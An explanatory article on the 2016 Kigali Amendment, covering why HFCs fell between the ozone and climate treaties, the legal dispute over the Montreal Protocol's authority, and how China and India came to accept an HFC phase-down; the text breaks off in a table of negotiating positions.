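# The Kigali Amendment and the Use of Existing Treaties for New Problems, from HFCs to AI

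## Why did both the ozone treaty and the climate treaty have a claim on HFCs?

The Kigali Amendment is an international agreement to cut the production and use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of synthetic gases found mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments adopted it in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, after about seven years of talks that ended in an all-night session. It amended the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments have phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, and 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it by October 2026, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the ozone treaties.

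HFCs do almost nothing to ozone, whereas every earlier group of chemicals in the Protocol was controlled because it depleted ozone. HFCs warm the air, which has a small indirect effect on the ozone layer, but nobody proposed to control them for that reason. They are greenhouse gases, and since 1992 governments have had a separate treaty for those, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Lawyers and diplomats argued for years over whether the ozone treaty gave governments authority to act on HFCs. The argument arose because the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals had created much of the market for HFCs.

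### How HFCs replaced the ozone-depleting gases

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents, would destroy the ozone layer. When governments began to restrict CFCs, manufacturers switched partly to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage to ozone, and then to HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do none directly. Andersen, Brack and Depledge (2014), in *A Global Response to HFCs*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, estimated that HCFCs and HFCs replaced CFCs and similar chemicals in only 15 per cent of applications; other substances, recycling and doing without covered the rest. But cooling relied heavily on the new gases, and demand for it was rising fast. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, fast enough to double every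 five to seven years.

Tonne for tonne, HFCs trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The usual measure is global warming potential (GWP), the warming that a tonne of a gas causes over a set period, normally 100 years, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Andersen and colleagues give HFC-134a, long the standard refrigerant in car air conditioners, a GWP of 1,300, so a leak of ten tonnes counts as 13,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Other HFCs have much higher GWPs, up to 12,400 according to Purohit, Höglund-Isaksson and colleagues (2020) in *Electricity savings and greenhouse gas emission reductions from global phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons*. Scientists revise these values from time to time, so totals in CO2-equivalent are strictly comparable only if they use the same set of GWPs.

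CFC-12, the gas that HFC-134a typically replaced, has a GWP of 10,200, so the switch cut the warming from each leaked tonne by almost nine-tenths. HFCs were still a problem because their volume was growing and because many uses by then had alternatives (ammonia, hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide itself) with a small fraction of the warming effect.

### The ozone regime

A treaty regime is a treaty, or a family of treaties, together with the meetings, secretariats, funds and expert bodies that run it. The ozone regime began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework convention in which governments accepted general duties to protect the ozone layer and cooperate on research, but left numerical limits for later. The Montreal Protocol set those limits in 1987. Its annexes list the controlled substances by name, in groups, and each group has its own timetable. To calculate its total for a group,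 a country weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. It can then choose which chemicals in the group to cut first. That weighting would have given a total of zero for HFCs, so the Kigali negotiators used global warming potential (GWP) instead.

Parties can change the Protocol by amendment or by adjustment. They have added new gases by amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 23 parties that had not ratified Kigali by October 2026 therefore had no duty to cut HFCs, although they remained bound by the older controls. An adjustment is much quicker and tightens the timetable for a substance already on the list. Under Article 2 of the Protocol, it binds every party already bound by the controls concerned six months after formal notification, with no ratification and no way to opt out. The parties try to agree adjustments by consensus. If that fails, they can adopt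 one by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting.

Andersen and colleagues counted four amendments and six adjustments to the Montreal Protocol by 2014. Birmpili (2018), of the Ozone Secretariat, describes in *Montreal Protocol at 30* how the treaty started modestly and grew through both kinds of change until it covered nearly 100 substances. HFCs were not on the list in 2016, so adding them required an amendment. Now that they are listed, governments can speed up the HFC timetable by adjustment, at least for the states that have ratified the Kigali Amendment.

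### The climate regime

The climate regime consists of the 1992 UNFCCC, its 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the 2015 Paris Agreement and their institutions. The UNFCCC defines greenhouse gases as gases that absorb and re-emit infrared radiation, which includes HFCs. Its drafters tried to avoid overlap with the ozone treaty by applying the commitments only to greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol". This left out CFCs and HCFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, but covered HFCs, which the ozone treaty did not control at the time. Developed countries have had to report their HFC emissions under the UNFCCC since 1994.

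Countries disagreed over whether the Kyoto Protocol should cover HFCs. The EU wanted targets for three gases at first, and perhaps for HFCs later. Norway proposed five gases, leaving out only HFCs. The United States and several other developed countries wanted all six, and they got them. The agreement included a concession that shows how closely the two treaties were already linked. Countries could measure their cuts in HFCs and two other kinds of fluorinated gas from 1995 instead of 1990, because the shift away from CFCs had sharply increased some countries' emissions in between.

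Kyoto's targets covered a basket of six gases. A country converted its emissions of all six to CO2-equivalent, added them together and had to reduce the total. It could do so without cutting HFCs, and since HFCs had by 2014 caused less than 1 per cent of total warming, a government looking for large reductions had more obvious places to start. The Paris Agreement has no HFC target either; each country sets its own overall contribution. Andersen and colleagues, arguing for an HFC amendment two years before one was adopted, called the result a "glaring regulatory gap". The phrase seems fair, because the climate regime covered HFCs by definition but had no rule specifically for them. The ozone regime, which had helped to create the problem, already had rules for this kind of product but did not list HFCs.

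### Controlling supply and controlling emissions

The two regimes also apply at different points in the life of a gas. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments limit production and consumption, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. If a country makes 100 tonnes of an HFC, imports 30 and exports 50, its consumption is 80 tonnes, even if all 80 are sealed inside new air conditioners and none escapes that year. The climate regime covers the gas that reaches the atmosphere, whenever that happens.

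Supply is easier to monitor than emissions, because chemical plants and customs posts are few compared with the millions of appliances that leak HFCs a little every year or all at once when scrapped. Reporting of HFC emissions has been patchy by comparison. In *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming*, Velders, Daniel and colleagues (2022) estimated global emissions from air measurements at remote stations and compared them with what governments had reported. Developed countries' reports covered only about half of the total for 2014 to 2018. They attributed most of the missing half to developing countries, which have lighter reporting duties, rather than to false reports.

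A limit on supply also gives chemical companies and equipment makers a clear signal about one product. It works only where buyers have alternatives, and HFC buyers mostly did. The Ozone Secretariat and Andersen and colleagues both base much of their case for using the ozone treaty on this point. The argument would not apply to carbon dioxide, which comes from burning fuel across the whole economy.

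Supply controls don't cover the gas already inside equipment, though, which is known as the bank. Velders and colleagues estimated that if all HFC production had stopped in 2023, HFCs would still be trapping about 0.03 watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface in 2050. If every leak had stopped as well, the figure would be about 0.01, so most of the remaining warming would come from old appliances and foams. When the drafters of the UNFCCC left CFCs to the ozone treaty, they probably assumed that ending production would end emissions, but CFCs continued to leak from the banks.

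Another awkward case is HFC-23, which is almost always an unintended by-product of making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. The climate regime once paid factories to destroy it. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, developed countries could meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. The scheme did not limit production, and the credits for HFC-23 were worth so much more than the cost of destroying it that some companies made extra HCFC-22 just to have more of the by-product to destroy. Between 2005 and June 2012, nineteen refrigerant manufacturers received 46 per cent of all the credits the scheme issued, worth well over $1 billion by an estimate that Andersen and colleagues cite. Governments later tightened the rules, and the EU barred such credits from its carbon market in 2013. A simple limit on supply would not have suited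 HFC-23 either, and the Kigali Amendment has separate rules for it.

### How much warming was at stake

The Ozone Secretariat reports that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have risen from 1.45 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2-equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 gigatonnes in 2050. The 2050 figure equals almost 8 per cent of the world's total emissions in 2025. Purohit and colleagues projected nearly the same amount, 4.3 gigatonnes in 2050, using a model that estimates demand for cooling from population, income and temperature. In their baseline, China produces a quarter of the 2050 emissions and India another 21 per cent.

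The starting figure of 1.45 gigatonnes is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Velders and colleagues used air measurements to estimate emissions in 2019 at only about 0.8 gigatonnes. They left out HFC-23, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. They also found that emissions in 2017 to 2019 were about 20 per cent below what Velders and others had projected in 2015, mainly because industrial and commercial refrigeration was using less of one particularly potent HFC than expected.

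Their paper is the more useful guide to warming, because it separates the effect of the amendment from that of rules that countries had already adopted for themselves:

| Scenario in Velders and colleagues | Emissions in 2050 (gigatonnes CO2-equivalent a year) | Warming from HFCs by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls (2015 projection) | 4.0–5.3 | 0.28–0.44°C |
| Recent trends and national policies, without Kigali | 1.9–3.6 | 0.14–0.31°C |
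| All countries comply with Kigali | 0.9–1.0 | about 0.04°C |

Compared with no controls, the amendment and the national policies together avoid roughly 0.24 to 0.40°C of warming. Kigali avoids about 0.10 to 0.27°C beyond what the national policies would avoid alone. That range may slightly understate Kigali's effect, since one of the policies counted as independent of it is a 2020 American law that follows much the same timetable. The Ozone Secretariat's figure of "up to 0.5°C" avoided by 2100 is at the top of older projections for uncontrolled HFCs, and is best read as an upper limit.

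These are all model results. Velders and colleagues used a simplified climate model and say they aimed to compare scenarios, not to find the best absolute value for the warming. Their Kigali scenario also assumes that every country joins and complies. Even so, a few tenths of a degree is a large effect for one family of industrial chemicals.

### Extension and delegation

Treaties often overlap like this. For instance, old CFCs removed from scrapped equipment fall under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste when they cross a border for disposal, and in 1995 governments had to settle when a recycled CFC stops being waste. A set of treaties and bodies that share a subject, with none ranking above the others, is called a regime complex. No higher authority could assign HFCs to the ozone or the climate regime, so governments had to work it out between the two.

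Instead of writing a new treaty, countries attached HFCs to an existing one, the Montreal Protocol, which makes it the host treaty. Kigali is a case of extension, meaning that the host treaty's own parties changed it to cover something new. The Montreal Protocol's institutions handle the production and consumption of HFCs, while countries still account for HFC emissions under the UNFCCC. The G20 countries had proposed this split in 2013.

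In delegation, by contrast, the parties to one treaty keep the overall goal but leave part of the problem to another body. The climate regime did this in 1997 with emissions from fuel burned on international flights and voyages, which governments had never managed to divide among countries. Under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries were to limit those emissions by working through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization.

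## Could an ozone treaty lawfully control gases that do not damage ozone?

In 2009 the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius made the first formal proposal to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Several developing countries objected that the Protocol's parties had no authority to do so, because HFCs do not deplete ozone and a climate treaty already covered them. *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (du Toit, 2024) lists China, India, Malaysia and the Dominican Republic among the opponents that year. Argentina, Brazil and Cuba were making the same argument by 2010.

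The opponents also had practical worries. In 2007 governments had brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, and developing countries doubted that they could meet the new dates while also restricting HFCs, the main substitute. Some also wanted to wait until climate negotiators had decided whether HFCs would stay in the next round of Kyoto targets. *High-global-warming-potential alternatives to ozone-depleting substances* (2009), a UN Environment Programme note by the Ozone Secretariat, reported that some parties regarded the Kyoto Protocol as the only proper instrument for HFCs. But it also reported clear recognition that the faster HCFC phase-out was driving some of the growth in HFC use.

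The legal objection also delayed negotiations. Parties to the Protocol negotiate treaty text in contact groups, which a meeting sets up for a particular topic. Opponents resisted a contact group on HFCs because joining one would have implied that the subject belonged in the Protocol, and they could block it because the parties normally proceed by consensus. Micronesia kept resubmitting its proposal, and the United States, Canada and Mexico added their own in 2010. The parties set up the first contact group on managing HFCs only in November 2015, six years after the first proposal, according to *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016), a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on environmental negotiations. Until then, delegates were limited to informal talks and workshops.

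### Article 2(2)(b) of the Vienna Convention

Supporters of the amendment, including the North American countries and the Pacific islands, answered that the parties had a legal and moral responsibility for HFCs. For the legal responsibility, they could cite Article 2(2)(b) of the 1985 Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty (reprinted in *The Ozone Treaties*). It requires parties to adopt measures and cooperate on policies to control human activities if they find that those activities cause, or will probably cause, "adverse effects resulting from modification or likely modification of the ozone layer". Article 1 defines adverse effects as changes in the environment, "including changes in climate", that do significant harm to human health, ecosystems or useful materials.

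Climate change is therefore a kind of harm that the Convention covers. The two sides disagreed about the cause. At a workshop in Paris in July 2014, one speaker argued that the parties had a duty to deal with HFCs because industry had created them specifically to replace ozone-depleting substances, and they were now contributing to climate change, an adverse effect under the Convention. Another agreed, because "this is a mess the MP [Montreal Protocol] created". IISD's *Briefing Note on the Workshop on HFC Management* (2014) reports both remarks without naming the speakers.

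The difficulty is the word "resulting". CFCs follow the whole sequence in the article: people release the gas, the ozone layer thins, and the thinning causes harm. Damage to the ozone layer also led governments to restrict CFCs and HCFCs, which led companies to sell HFCs, which warm the planet by trapping heat. Ozone loss is therefore part of the history of HFCs, but the warming does not result from any change in the ozone layer, since a tonne of HFC-134a would trap just as much heat if the layer had never been damaged.

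Article 2(1), which contains the Convention's general duty, is slightly more helpful to the supporters. It covers adverse effects that result from "human activities which modify or are likely to modify the ozone layer". The activity must cause the harm, but the harm need not result from changes to the ozone layer. The direct warming from CFCs would qualify, since making CFCs damages ozone. But making HFCs hardly affects ozone, so the wording covers them only if the "activity" is something as broad as manufacturing refrigerants.

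The small indirect effect of HFCs on ozone also does little to strengthen the legal case for controlling them under the Protocol. Du Toit notes that greenhouse gases in general can cool the stratosphere and encourage the clouds that help form the ozone hole. If that were enough to bring a gas under the Protocol, carbon dioxide would also qualify, and no government was proposing to include it.

The Convention's drafters also considered substitutes. They defined "alternative substances" in Article 1, called for research on them in Article 3, and in an annex asked parties to share information about their risks. These provisions can be read as evidence that the side effects of substitutes were always part of the treaty's subject, but they are weak support for a duty to restrict HFCs because they call for research and information, not controls.

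The objectors had the stronger argument about the wording of Article 2(2)(b). The supporters' point about history was still a good reason for the ozone parties to act, though it was only partly true, because some of the growth in HFCs came from rising demand for cooling, which would have occurred under any treaty. The parties had also already taken some responsibility for the climate effects of their own decisions. When they accelerated the HCFC phase-out in 2007, they told the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs, to give priority to projects whose substitutes did less damage to the climate.

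### The same question in an American court

A US federal appeals court decided a similar question in *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* in August 2017. Congress had implemented the Montreal Protocol through part of the Clean Air Act. Under section 612, companies may not replace an ozone-depleting substance with a substitute that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers harmful when a safer one is available. The agency keeps lists of acceptable and prohibited substitutes. It accepted HFCs in the 1990s, and many manufacturers adopted them. Because of HFCs' effect on the climate, the agency prohibited certain HFCs in 2015 in uses such as car air conditioners, aerosols and shop refrigerators. Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, which made HFC-134a, sued.

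The court ruled by two votes to one that the EPA could not use section 612 to make companies that had already switched to HFCs switch again. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that a manufacturer replaces an ozone-depleting substance when it switches to a substitute. If it later gives up the HFC, it is replacing a substance that does not deplete ozone, and section 612 does not cover that change. The EPA had argued that a manufacturer keeps replacing the original substance every time it uses the substitute. Judge Robert Wilkins, who dissented on this point, thought the word "replace" was ambiguous and the agency's interpretation reasonable. Under the ruling, the agency could still stop companies that still used ozone-depleting substances from moving to the prohibited HFCs.

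The EPA's position resembled the argument from Article 2(2)(b). In both cases a law about ozone-depleting substances had created a market for HFCs, and officials wanted to use the same law to deal with the consequences. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol could amend their treaty themselves, while the EPA had to rely on its existing statute until Congress passed a separate law on HFCs in 2020.

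### Changing the list by agreement

Article 1 of the Protocol defines a controlled substance as one that appears in the annexes, and the Protocol has no chemical test for what counts as one. Andersen and colleagues concluded that the parties could in principle control anything they chose to list, but acknowledged that the treaty's title and preamble refer to substances that deplete the ozone layer.

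They also suggested that governments could avoid calling an ozone-safe gas a controlled substance by creating a category of "other substances", with similar limits but continuing emissions. A separate category would fit HFCs because the parties had always aimed to phase out controlled substances completely, apart from a few exemptions, whereas the HFC proposals were only for a phase-down. Creating the category would not have answered the objection about authority, because the parties would still have needed the power to do so. At Kigali the parties took the more direct route of listing HFCs in a new Annex F and adding that annex to the definition of controlled substances.

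The parties did not need Article 2(2)(b) to control HFCs. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is separate from the Vienna ozone convention, allows the parties to a treaty to amend it by agreement. Under Article 9 of the ozone convention, any party may propose an amendment to a protocol, and if the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. They must take account of relevant scientific and technical considerations, but Article 9 does not restrict the amendment's subject matter. The decision adopting the Kigali Amendment cites this procedure as its basis.

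An objector could reply that a protocol should not go further than its parent convention. Article 8 of the Convention gives this some support, since it provides for protocols "pursuant to Article 2". But the objection had limited practical force, because in 2016 the same 197 parties belonged to both treaties and no court could have struck the amendment down. Under Article 11 of the Convention, a dispute goes to compulsory arbitration or to the International Court of Justice only if the disputing parties have accepted this in advance. Otherwise the last resort is a conciliation commission, which can only make recommendations.

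Jake Werksman of the European Commission told the 2014 workshop that no legal barrier prevented governments from acting on HFCs under either treaty, and that they had not made progress because they were not politically ready. That seems right. The objectors could reasonably argue that the existing text did not oblige the parties to control HFCs, but their argument that the parties could not lawfully amend it was much weaker.

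### Russia's statement at Kigali

In November 2015 the parties met in Dubai and agreed to work towards an HFC amendment in 2016. *A gift from the Montreal Protocol parties to the Climate Convention* (2015), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, described this as agreement that the Protocol had legal jurisdiction over HFCs. At least five governments disagreed, and just before the parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Russia made a statement on behalf of itself, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The full text is in UNEP's *Annex III* to the meeting's official report.

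The five countries said that HFCs do not destroy ozone and so "do not fall within the mandate of the Montreal Protocol". They argued that the parties could discuss HFCs only because of a "compromise consensus", a shared wish to use the Protocol's machinery against climate change. In their view, any regulation of HFCs would therefore depend on voluntary commitments that were, in effect, outside the mandate.

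Russia's main concern was money. Governments had created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to help developing countries protect the ozone layer, and the five countries argued that donors had never agreed to pay for work on HFCs. They proposed financing that work only through voluntary contributions. The EU objected that many developing countries had made reliable funding a condition of the deal. According to UNEP's official report, the five withdrew the proposal but stated for the record that they would treat their contributions for HFCs as voluntary.

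They did not block the amendment, so the dispute over authority lost most of its importance. A government that thought HFCs lay outside the Protocol could avoid the new limits by not ratifying, and one that ratified accepted them whatever it thought of the original mandate. The statement did not change the text of those obligations, and the Protocol does not allow reservations, the formal exceptions that states can attach to some treaties. The mandate still made a practical difference to the Fund. All its developed-country members pay into it, so a country could end up helping to pay for HFC projects without having accepted HFC controls.

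The parties also passed up a chance to explain their authority in the amendment itself. In the final session, the United States proposed a preamble paragraph linking the amendment to the climate effects of the move from HCFCs to HFCs. Another delegation objected that the proposal came late and that the contact group had never discussed it, and the United States settled for a mention in the meeting report. Because the parties adopted the amendment by consensus, it was valid even though they never agreed on why an ozone treaty should contain it. Leaving that question unresolved probably allowed Russia and the United States to accept the same text.

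### Keeping HFCs in the climate regime

The opponents also feared that adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol would remove them from the climate regime. The UNFCCC's duties apply to greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", and HFCs were included only because the Protocol did not list them. If the parties listed them, a literal reader could conclude that governments no longer had to report HFC emissions or adopt policies on them under the UNFCCC, even though its text had not changed.

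At the 2014 workshop, Dan Bondi Ogolla of the UNFCCC secretariat called the phrase a "jurisdictional carve-out" and asked whether the climate regime would continue to cover HFCs if the ozone regime took them on. Arancha Hinojal, of the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, thought the two sets of rules would not conflict if they were complementary, and recommended a clause in the amendment to clarify its effect on the climate treaties. Without such a clause, governments would have to rely on the general rules for successive treaties on the same subject, whose results depend on which states have joined which treaty.

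The EU had tried to get the climate regime's support beforehand. At the 2013 UNFCCC conference in Warsaw, it proposed a decision urging governments to reduce HFC production and consumption under the Montreal Protocol, to complement the UNFCCC's work on emissions. The EU did not think the decision was legally necessary, but wanted it as a political signal. The conference did not reach consensus, so the ozone parties had to address the overlap between the two treaties in their own text.

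On the last full day of negotiations at Kigali, Saudi Arabia asked for a specific reference to the UNFCCC. India wanted the text to make clear that the amendment would not add obligations under the Kyoto Protocol, and the United States and Micronesia offered similar language. Australia warned that the nuances mattered and suggested leaving the wording to the legal drafting group. The result was Article III, a single sentence providing that the amendment is not intended to except HFCs from the commitments in Articles 4 and 12 of the UNFCCC, or in Articles 2, 5, 7 and 10 of the Kyoto Protocol. These articles deal mainly with policies, emission inventories and reporting. Article III does not list the Kyoto article on emission targets, presumably because the targets apply to gases that Kyoto names individually, including HFCs, and so did not depend on the phrase about the Montreal Protocol.

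Article III states the ozone parties' intent. It does not amend the UNFCCC, which they had no power to do, but it carries weight because almost the same governments belong to both regimes. A government that accepts the amendment would find it hard to argue later that its climate commitments no longer covered HFCs. The clause also met the opponents' concern without giving either regime sole responsibility for HFCs.

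### Would other problems follow?

Some people who accepted that the parties could add HFCs still doubted that they should. Legal Planet's post described the worry that acting beyond the Protocol's original mission would dilute it, and that its success would lead people to try to use it for any environmental problem. At the 2014 workshop, one speaker asked governments to consider the precedent for other substances where the two regimes overlap. Another pointed out that any duties developing countries accepted on HFCs might become a model for their duties on other greenhouse gases.

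The risk depends on which justification one accepts. If the parties may list whatever they agree to list, the only limit is their consent. The argument that the Protocol should control HFCs because it led to their use is weaker as a reading of Article 2(2)(b), but it sets a limit because it applies only to chemicals that came into use as replacements for controlled ones. It would exclude sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas that did not replace any ozone-depleting substance, and would barely apply to perfluorocarbons, which replaced such substances only in very minor uses. Nitrous oxide needs neither justification because it depletes ozone as well as warming the planet. It would fit the Protocol's title better than HFCs do, but the Kigali Amendment did not add it.

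The argument from responsibility may also apply to hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which companies are using to replace some HFCs. HFOs have little effect on the climate but break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a persistent chemical that researchers have found in water, plants and people. Du Toit warns that the HFC phase-down could shift the harm from the climate to water and ecosystems. At Kigali, India wanted the text to state that HFOs would not be controlled, and the parties left them off the list of controlled substances.

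## Why did the countries that had blocked an HFC deal agree to one?

Micronesia and Mauritius, small island states with no HFC industry to protect, proposed HFC controls in 2009. By mid-2013, more than 110 countries supported a later proposal from the United States, Canada and Mexico, according to *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart, 2013), a brief for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. China, India and Brazil did not support it, and the talks could not start without a consensus.

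China mattered most. *Growing Apart* (Yang 2023), a study of the Chinese and Indian positions, puts China's share of world HFC production at two-thirds.

### China changes its position

Besides the legal objection, Chinese delegates argued that the price and supply of substitutes for HFCs were uncertain. Hart thought the real obstacles were domestic. When China agreed to give up HCFCs, its state-owned chemical companies invested heavily in HFC plants, which they could not convert to make the next generation of refrigerants. At Sinochem Lantian, which dominated the Chinese market for HFC-134a, net profits from that gas and similar substitutes rose by 48 per cent between 2010 and 2011.

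China also split responsibility for the two treaties between agencies. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), a powerful planning agency, was responsible for greenhouse gases and represented China in the climate talks. The much weaker environment ministry led the delegation to the Montreal Protocol. NDRC officials were reluctant to support a climate measure in talks where another agency represented China, and the environment ministry could not overrule the chemical companies.

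In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at Sunnylands in California and agreed to use "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol" to phase down HFCs. Their agreement, published in the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013), also kept HFCs within the climate regime for accounting and reporting. Hart considered this provision the only way to get the NDRC's support. In September the G20 leaders adopted nearly the same formula, and Obama and Xi went further by endorsing a contact group to consider an amendment. The White House's *United States, China, and Leaders of G-20 Countries Announce Historic Progress* lists India, Brazil, Argentina and Saudi Arabia among the countries that accepted the G20 text.

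The leaders' promises had little effect when the parties to the Protocol met in Bangkok that October. India, supported by Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, asked them to delete the HFC proposals from the agenda, Radhakrishnan (2013) reported in *Montreal Protocol*, an article for the Indian magazine *Down To Earth*. South Africa broke with Brazil, India and China and called for a contact group. China asked only for a non-binding discussion group, less than Xi had accepted about six weeks earlier. The week ended without a decision on a contact group, according to Radhakrishnan's *Montreal Protocol Meeting (MOP 25)*.

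Still, China had stopped defending India's position. China had previously supported about half of India's interventions at Protocol meetings, Yang found, but it supported none in Bangkok.

### Why Chinese industry could live with a phase-down

Yang attended Protocol meetings from 2017 to 2019 and interviewed delegates, companies and experts, many of whom had been through the whole negotiation. Yang's main argument about China is that its exports gave it a reason to agree. China was the world's largest exporter of air conditioners, and its domestic sales had levelled off in cities by 2008 and in the countryside by 2012. Its foreign customers were turning away from HFCs. The EU banned HFC-134a in new models of car air conditioner in 2011, and governments in the United States and Japan were discussing restrictions. Exporters would have to adapt to these rules whatever China did, and a single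 global timetable would be easier to plan for.

Appliance makers had already begun switching to propane, which has very little warming effect. Between 2011 and 2013 they obtained more than $50 million from the Multilateral Fund, mostly to convert production lines from HCFCs directly to propane. By 2015 they could make four to five million propane air conditioners a year.

The chemical companies were less willing, but by the end of 2012 most of the large ones had made deals with DuPont, Honeywell or Arkema, foreign firms with the patents and distribution channels for newer products. In 2010, one Chinese company announced a plant to make HFO-1234yf, the main replacement for HFC-134a in cars, for DuPont. Yang treats these deals as early adaptation to HFC limits. The evidence is mixed, because two of the products, HFC-152a and HFC-245fa, were HFCs that governments later listed at Kigali, so the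 companies seem to have been hedging.

China agreed to freeze HFCs in 2024, earlier than most of its HFC industry wanted. Yang compared China's final position with reports by Chinese industry bodies and research institutes, and found that industries accounting for 84 per cent of the sector by value wanted a freeze between 2027 and 2029, or at least after 2024. The Sunnylands agreement had also come sooner than expected. A Chinese scientist who had worked on the Protocol for years told Yang that they had expected a change, but "we did not know it came so soon".

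China's government went further than its industry wanted, probably because of the National Development and Reform Commission. A climate plan for 2011 to 2015 had given the commission a mandate to control HFC emissions. According to Hart's industry sources, it warned chemical companies in early 2013 that it would not tolerate a continued refusal to discuss a phase-down. Yang concludes that exports made regulation bearable for Chinese companies, and that an authoritarian government could then commit to more than they wanted.

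### India makes its own proposal

Indian companies sold mainly at home, so foreign rules put little pressure on them. The home market was also growing. SRF, India's largest HFC producer, expected growth of 10 to 12 per cent a year and tripled its capacity in 2014. In addition, the leading substitute for HFC-134a was under patent.

Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed with Obama in September 2013 to set up a joint task force on HFCs. But his government was near the end of its term and weakened by corruption scandals, and the environment ministry did not support the change. In Bangkok the head of the Indian delegation used the task force as a reason to wait, arguing that India could not act under the Protocol until the bilateral talks had made progress.

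China's shift worried Indian officials and companies more than American pressure did, according to Yang's interviews. They felt "betrayed", and suspected that India would miss out on markets, technology and money. But the government changed its position only after Narendra Modi became prime minister in May 2014. He wanted foreign investment and closer ties to global supply chains, and American negotiators linked possible investment in India's power sector to an agreement on climate. That September, in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India* (2014), the two leaders recognised the need to use the Protocol's institutions to reduce HFCs.

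In April 2015 India submitted its own amendment, under which developing countries would freeze HFCs in 2031 and finish the phase-down by 2050. Developed countries would pay the full cost of converting factories, not just the extra cost of complying. Indian manufacturers wanted as much delay as possible. Among research groups, the Centre for Science and Environment wanted a faster phase-down, while the Council on Energy, Environment and Water supported the government's proposal. But the Council estimated that HFO-1234yf would eventually cost only about three times as much as HFC-134a, whereas industry associations had claimed seven to eight times.

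Yang attributes India's later compromise to its democratic system, in which the government listened to manufacturers and research groups and took a position between them. This explains the choice of dates better than it explains India's change of position in 2014. India was just as democratic under Singh, when it refused to negotiate, so the change of leader must have mattered too.

### The Dubai pathway

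In 2015 the 54 countries of the African group joined the supporters of an HFC amendment, according to *Nearly 200 Countries Adopt Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol* (2016), a briefing by the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development (IGSD), which campaigned for the amendment. In Dubai in November 2015, the parties adopted the Dubai pathway, a plan that provided for extra meetings in 2016 to negotiate an amendment.

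Under the plan, negotiators would first look for solutions to a list of practical problems, including funding, patents, safety and hot climates, and only then work on treaty text. Birmpili counts this sequence among the main reasons for the agreement. The sequence let reluctant governments learn what they would get before they accepted any limits.

The Gulf states and Pakistan used this opportunity to say they doubted that the substitutes would work well enough in their summers, because air conditioners lose capacity and efficiency as the outside air gets hotter. In Geneva in April 2016, the parties agreed in principle to exempt certain kinds of air conditioner in very hot countries. In Vienna in July, they settled the remaining practical issues and began to compare the four formal proposals, from North America, the island states, the EU and India.

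### What the four proposals would cost

The parties also asked the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to estimate what each proposal would achieve and what it would cost the Multilateral Fund. The panel presented its results in Kigali in October. They appear in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016), IISD's record of the meeting. For developing countries they were:

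| Proposal | Emissions avoided by 2050 (million tonnes CO2-equivalent) | Cost to the Fund (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| North American | 75,850 | 3.4–5.3 |
| Island states | 74,890 | 4.6–7.0 |
| EU | 53,260 | 5.6–8.5 |
| Indian | 26,130 | 9.3–14.2 |

India's proposal would have avoided about a third as many tonnes as the North American one and cost the Fund nearly three times as much, or about eight times as much per tonne. The panel counted the cost of converting factories, so the slower schedules presumably cost more because companies would have built more HFC factories before the limits began. The proposals differed much less for developed countries, where all four would have avoided between 10,000 and 12,500 million tonnes.

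The panel's estimates were rough. It told delegates that HFC consumption was hard to forecast, and it left out some costs, such as preparing projects and training officials. Saudi Arabia and several other developing countries wanted it to estimate every cost of conversion, and the EU thought different assumptions would have made its own proposal look better. But the gap was so wide that changing these details probably would not have closed it.

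The estimates were more useful to donors than to India. Developed countries would pay for the Fund, so they had financial as well as environmental reasons to want early dates. Indian companies would benefit from a delay, while other countries would bear most of the consequences.

### Two timetables for developing countries

Developing countries had arrived in Vienna with six different positions. The Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy and climate organisation, compared the baseline years and freeze years that governments wanted in July with those they accepted in October. A country calculates its permitted amount of HFCs from the baseline years, and its HFC use must stop growing in the freeze year.

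| Country or group | Baseline and freeze sought in Vienna | Baseline and freeze accepted in Kigali |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America, Pacific islands | 2017–2019, 2021 | 2020–2022, 2024 |
| China | 2019–2025, 2025–2026 | 2020–2022, 2024 |
| Pakistan | 2019–2025, 2025–2026 | 2024–2026, 2028 |
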